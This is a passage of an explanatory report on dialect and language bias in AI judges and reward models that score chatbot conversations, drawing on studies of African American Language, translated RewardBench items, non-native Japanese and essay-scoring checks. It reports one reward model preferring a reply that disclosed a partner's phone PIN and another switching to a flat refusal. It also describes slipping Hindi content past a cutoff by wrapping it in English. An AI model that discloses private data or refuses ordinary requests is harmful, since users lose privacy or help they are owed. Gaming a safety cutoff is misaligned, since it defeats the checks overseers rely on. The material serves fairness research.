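In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on paired texts in the two varieties. They used the 1,843 items in RewardBench that are not programming questions, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. Software converted the prompts and replies into AAL using ten grammatical rules and ten rules for spelling words as speakers pronounce them. In earlier checks, AAL speakers found each grammatical rule at least 91.4 percent accurate. They rated texts converted with the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

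All 17 reward models picked the preferred reply less often when the text was converted to African American Language (AAL). The average fell by 4 percentage points, from about 78 to 74 percent, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one item, someone asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model favoured a refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but favoured a reply that gave the PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In another item, about where to euthanise a sick dog, the conversion changed only the replies, yet a reward model switched from favouring a sympathetic answer to favouring a flat refusal.

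The models also gave AAL versions of replies lower scores than mainstream versions of the same replies. The effect sizes ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 (0.5 is conventionally considered medium and 0.8 large). But this result didn't hold across 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets. Six models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine the AAL version and two neither.

Tweets without prompts are a poor test of reward models, so the mixed result doesn't show that they are unbiased. The result does suggest that awkward conversion explains part of the gap on RewardBench, since a reward model should prefer natural writing. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of bias because both replies in a pair were converted the same way, although garbled wording could also make the better reply harder to recognise.

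When the prompt was in African American Language (AAL), all 17 models scored a reply in mainstream English above one in AAL. Training on these scores would push a chatbot to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

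This study tests the scoring of AI replies, so it is directly relevant to how companies train chatbots. But its accuracy test converted both the prompts and the replies to AAL. In practice, an AAL speaker will more often get a reply in mainstream English, and the 4-point drop in accuracy may be larger or smaller in that case.

### Dialect in the user's own words

Some scores rate users, for example on how skilfully they work with AI. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues tested how models judge people's writing in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), using 2,019 tweets in African American Language, each paired with a mainstream version that expressed the same intent. Three models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness.

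When the models rated the tweets separately, they generally gave the mainstream versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. Most of these gaps were small or moderate; the effect size for articulateness was about 0.6 to 0.7. The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52 percent. Labeling each tweet's variety in the side-by-side ratings widened the gaps further for the DeepSeek and OpenAI models. Other versions of Meta's Llama model also tended to favor the mainstream versions, but rating the tweets together didn't consistently increase their bias.

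This tests the scoring of tweets rather than exchanges with an AI. A pairwise judge usually compares two replies to the same user, so the user's dialect is the same for both and can't favour either reply in this way. The risk of bias is greater if an employer ranks staff by how well they use AI and shows a judge two people's transcripts at once. Scoring each transcript separately would probably reduce the bias but not remove it.

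*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is closer to a test of how classifiers read feedback. A language model translated 17,479 tweets from African American Language into mainstream English and back. Six open models then labelled each version positive, negative or neutral.

Translation errors could have caused labels to change between the original and the mainstream version. The researchers therefore also ran the comparison on only those tweets that kept the same label when translated back into AAL and whose back-translation AAL speakers had judged natural. Even among these, the mainstream version received a different label in 13 percent of cases for the most consistent model and 48 percent for the least consistent.

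These figures include changes in every direction, so they don't show that models rate AAL as more negative. If the changes cancelled out, a group's average satisfaction score would be right even though many individual labels were wrong.

The same study also examined which grammatical features trigger a preference for mainstream English, though in generation rather than scoring. The researchers split each tweet into a beginning and an ending, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the AAL and mainstream endings. The preference was strongest in tweets with clause-level features, especially negative concord, where several negatives express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". Markers before the verb, as in "she done finished", also had a fairly strong effect.

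The researchers sorted existing tweets by feature instead of adding or removing features, so other differences between the tweets may have contributed to the result. The result also doesn't establish that negative concord changes sentiment labels, but negative concord would be a sensible feature to test first because a classifier could easily mistake the extra negatives for displeasure.

None of these studies directly tests an interaction-quality score for dialect bias by giving a judge two versions of a complete AI conversation that differ only in the user's dialect.

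### The same replies in different languages

The evidence on languages is more direct, because researchers have compared scores for translations of the same AI replies. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompted judges and four reward models on professional translations of RewardBench, covering 23 languages. The judges' average scores differed between languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text online, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's average score and its share of web pages.

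A half-point difference in scores between languages matters if a company counts every reply below 3 as bad. Suppose its scores for Italian replies are normally distributed around 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so 31 percent fall below 3. If the judge scores the same replies half a point higher in Hindi, only 16 percent fall below 3, and the Hindi service appears to have about half as many failures.

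Developers often validate judges by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better reply gets the higher score. This measure can't detect whether a judge scores one language higher overall, because adding half a point to both replies in a Hindi pair doesn't change which one wins. Bradley–Terry training ignores such shifts too, so it doesn't ensure that Hindi scores are comparable to English ones.

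On safety questions, one reward model picked the better reply 93 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. But when the same cutoff score was applied to both languages, 23 percent of the English replies passed and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones did. One reply accepted the premise of a question asking why free speech leads to hate speech. It scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so the cutoff blocked it only in English.

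Zhou and colleagues tested two other judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, and found gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Both models are much less capable than the strongest current models, which may show smaller gaps.

Models tended to give higher scores to text that was less predictable to them, but scores still differed by language after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers suggest that a model may score replies in an unfamiliar language more leniently. If so, AAL may score lower than Hindi because a model treats it as faulty English rather than as another variety, though the experiments don't test this.

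Judges can also favour one language over another when they compare answers in two languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most judges favoured the English answer when the two answers were in different languages. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found no preference for English in four judges that compared English and Chinese translations of the same answer. Those judges usually declared a tie, and when they didn't, they chose Chinese more often than English. The two studies may disagree because they used different judges and languages.

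Yin also gave the judges 419 ordinary comparisons in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Switching from English changed 10.7 to 14.4 percent of verdicts, and every judge was most accurate in English. Some verdicts might have changed even if the same comparison had been repeated in English, so language may not explain all of these changes.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends validating a judge in every language where researchers use it, with a confidence estimate for each. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this validation should compare score levels as well as pairwise accuracy.

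### Accent, age and gender

Speech recognition can also introduce errors into the scores of voice assistants. The judge may read a software transcript, and Deas and colleagues cite earlier research that found speech-recognition software biased against AAL. If the software garbles a request that the assistant handled correctly, the judge may mark a good answer as irrelevant. An assistant that works from the same garbled text may really answer badly, so researchers need the original audio to tell a scoring error from a bad answer.

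*FAIIR* (2024) reports a related check on software that tags the issues raised in conversations with a youth mental-health service. Accuracy, measured by F1, was similar across 27 subgroups defined by gender, sexual orientation, identity or ethnicity, with a standard deviation below 0.025 within each of the four categories. The subgroups covered only 17 percent of the service's users.

Similar F1 scores don't guarantee similar error rates. Suppose an issue comes up in 8 percent of one group's conversations and 16 percent of another's, and the software catches 70 percent of cases in both. It can then have the same F1 for each group with false-alarm rates of 5 percent for the first and 11 percent for the second. The software identifies topics, which is a different task from rating quality. None of the studies described here tests whether scores of AI conversations change when only the speaker's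 accent, age or gender differs.

### When human raters share the bias

Comparing a judge with human raters can reveal only the biases that the raters don't share. According to Mire and colleagues, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that toxicity detection and labelling were often biased against African American Language (AAL), so AAL tweets were more likely to be labelled "offensive".

If raters wrongly call harmless AAL tweets offensive, a classifier that copies their mistakes will agree with them more closely than an accurate one, as happened with the program that always picked the longer answer. A developer who chooses by agreement with raters will then pick the biased classifier. Hiring more raters with the same bias would reduce random error in the ratings but leave the bias in place.

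*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) measured a bias of this kind in people and models on the same texts. Learners of Japanese had written emails to ask for a recommendation letter or a deadline extension, or to decline a request, and native speakers had rewritten the emails without changing their content. A total of 1,536 native speakers each rated the writer of one email on a scale of 1 to 5. Six language models then rated the writers of 145 pairs of emails. Neither the people nor the models had any information about the writers.

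| How much lower the learners' emails scored (points) | Native speakers | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (fluent, clear, precise) | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Status (intelligent, competent, educated) | 0.57 | 0.62 |

All six models rated the learners lower on fluency, status, and a third measure covering warmth and trustworthiness. On that third measure, people rated the learners 0.49 points lower, and every model's gap was smaller. The fluency gap isn't necessarily bias, because some of the learners' emails may really have been less clear. The status gap is much harder to defend, because grammar in a second language is weak evidence of intelligence.

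A developer who compared GPT-5.4 with these human raters would find that it penalised learners' status about as much as they did, and might take that as proof of accuracy. The models' explanations wouldn't expose the problem either, because they mentioned the writer's competence in at most 11 percent of cases, even though the models had marked learners down on competence.

The study shows that removing names and nationalities isn't enough to remove the effect, because people and models both reacted to the writing itself. The emails were in Japanese, so the study can't show how large the effect would be for second-language speakers of English who talk to a chatbot.

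### Subgroup checks from essay scoring

Testing companies have worried for decades about software that marks essays, and their checks transfer easily to conversations. The best-known standards come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012). As Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, report them, three thresholds are in wide use:

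- The weighted kappa or correlation between software and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between software and humans should be less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans.
- The standardised mean difference should be less than 0.15.

The last of these is

SMD = (average software score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

These thresholds apply to the whole population, but researchers can calculate the same measures for each group. In the example with groups A and B, suppose human raters correctly label 8 percent of each group's conversations bad, so the standard deviation of their labels is 0.27. The judge's SMD is then 0.08 for A and 0.32 for B. With B at 5 percent of traffic, the overall SMD is only 0.09, so the judge would pass the overall check but clearly fail for B.

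An SMD of 0 doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, because misses and false alarms can cancel out. A judge that caught only 40 percent of B's bad conversations would still report the correct rate of 8 percent if it also wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of the good ones. Companies should also compare agreement by group. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), researchers typically run or report only the mean difference.

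The testing company ETS also considers context. Its *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) describes a test in which the SMD for a racial or ethnic group reached 0.12 on one question and 0.145 on another. ETS accepted the 0.12 because the group was small and a review found no fairness problem with the question. It stopped using the other question to compute reported scores because the wording was potentially troublesome, the group was large and many of its members' scores would have changed substantially.

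It is reasonable to be cautious about results from small groups, but not to dismiss them. In a group of 100 people, with a correlation of 0.7 between software and human scores, a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.12 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.03 to 0.27. The software's bias could be close to zero or well over the threshold, and only more data can show which.

ETS also recommends taking answers that received the same human rating and comparing the software's scores for them across groups. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) does this with English learners' essays, because a model can put essays in the correct band and still give some groups lower raw scores within that band.

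The comparison can mislead if the human ratings are unreliable. Suppose A's conversations average 4 and B's average 3, and half the variation in ratings within each group is error. If raters give a conversation 3.5, its true quality is probably about 3.75 if it comes from A and 3.25 if it comes from B, because errors are more likely to have pushed the rating away from the group's average than towards it. A perfect judge would score A's conversation half a point higher and appear biased towards A. Averaging several raters' scores reduces this problem.

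All these checks treat human ratings as correct, so a judge can pass them despite having a bias that the raters share. They are most useful for finding bias that the software adds. For instance, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable differences between software and human scores for essays from certain demographic groups on the GRE, a test for graduate school admission.

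### Matched transcripts and raters who speak the dialect

Matched transcripts can test for dialect bias without relying on human ratings. The kettle shop could take a conversation and have an AAL speaker rewrite only the customer's messages. If the judge is rating the chatbot's replies, its score should stay the same. Rewriting only the replies or only the last message would test the other two routes.

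With 400 matched pairs of good conversations, the judge in the example would wrongly flag about 20 in one version and 48 in the other, a difference too large to be due to chance. Like the earlier tests of invariance, this one needs some pairs that differ in quality.

The rewriting has to sound natural, because clumsy wording may itself affect the judge's score. That is a good reason to pay speakers of the dialect to do it instead of relying on conversion rules. Matched transcripts also can't show whether the chatbot gives dialect speakers worse service, because its replies are the same in both versions. To test for that, the shop should send both versions of a request to the chatbot and have people compare the answers.

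People who speak the dialect can also serve as raters. They are less likely to mistake ordinary grammar for rudeness and more likely to notice when a chatbot has misunderstood. But they don't all speak or think alike, and some may share the wider society's attitudes towards their dialect. The three AAL speakers who checked the tweet translations came from the West Coast and the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic, and the researchers want to add Southern speakers. A company should measure agreement among such raters and not assume that one person's ratings represent a whole community.

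### Error rates and corrections for each group

Estimating a judge's error rates separately for each group takes far more labels than estimating them overall. If group B makes up 5 percent of traffic and 8 percent of its conversations are bad, a random sample would need 25,000 conversations to include 100 bad ones from B. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) found a similar shortage in a California science test. English learners wrote about 14 percent of the answers, but on around 60 percent of the questions with about 200 English-learner answers, ten or fewer of those answers earned full marks. Oversampling the group helps, but the overall rates then need the usual reweighting.

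The company also has to know who belongs to each group. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids collecting demographic data by defining the minority as users who gave high ratings no more than 60 percent of the time. This may help a model learn from users who are harder to please, but it can't show whether the model scores speakers of a dialect inaccurately, because it groups users by their ratings rather than by how they speak.

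Once a company has error rates for each group, it can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each group separately. For B, this gives (16.6 − 12) / (70 − 12), or 8 percent, which is the true rate. If the company instead uses the overall error rates for both groups, including a false-alarm rate of 5.35 percent, the corrected rates are 7.5 percent for A and 17.5 percent for B. The combined rate is still correct, but the false gap between the groups grows from 6.4 to 10 points.

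A group-specific correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the company had labelled only B's 46 good conversations from the random sample, the interval for the false-alarm rate would be 5 to 23 percent, which would allow a corrected rate anywhere from 0 to about 18 percent. If the company's raters share the judge's bias, the correction will reproduce the biased rate.

The correction also changes only the group's total, so a customer whose conversation the judge wrongly flagged still has the wrong label. This matters if the company acts on single conversations. Setting a different cutoff for each group would change individual labels, but two people with the same score could then receive different labels because software had assigned them to different groups.

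People can exploit language-specific cutoffs. Zhou and colleagues set separate cutoffs for English and Hindi so that a reward model accepted half of the items in each language. They then put English text around Hindi content. A language detector classified 44 percent of these mixed prompts as English, so the more lenient English cutoff applied to them, and acceptance rose to 75 percent. The cutoffs would also treat honest users inconsistently, because many bilingual people mix languages.

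### Changing the judge

Fixing the judge would be better than correcting its scores afterwards, but attempts so far have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give each AAL tweet the scores it had given the mainstream version. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it for others. Results were also inconsistent when the model compared tweets side by side.

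*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports steadier gains from adjusting a model's internal activations while it runs. In Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the share of stable tweets whose sentiment label changed with dialect fell from 23 to 13 percent. In the other five models, it fell by 4 to 9 points. The method is useful but requires access to the model's internals, and in every model the labels of at least 13 percent of stable tweets still changed with dialect.

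Translating every message into mainstream English before scoring would hide the dialect from the judge. But it could also remove tone that a satisfaction score needs, and the translation could introduce errors.

A narrower rubric may be the easiest change to try. The kettle shop can score whether the customer got a working kettle by the date he needed it, instead of how smoothly the conversation went. His grammar has less bearing on that, although the shop would still need matched transcripts to check that grammar doesn't affect the judge's scores.
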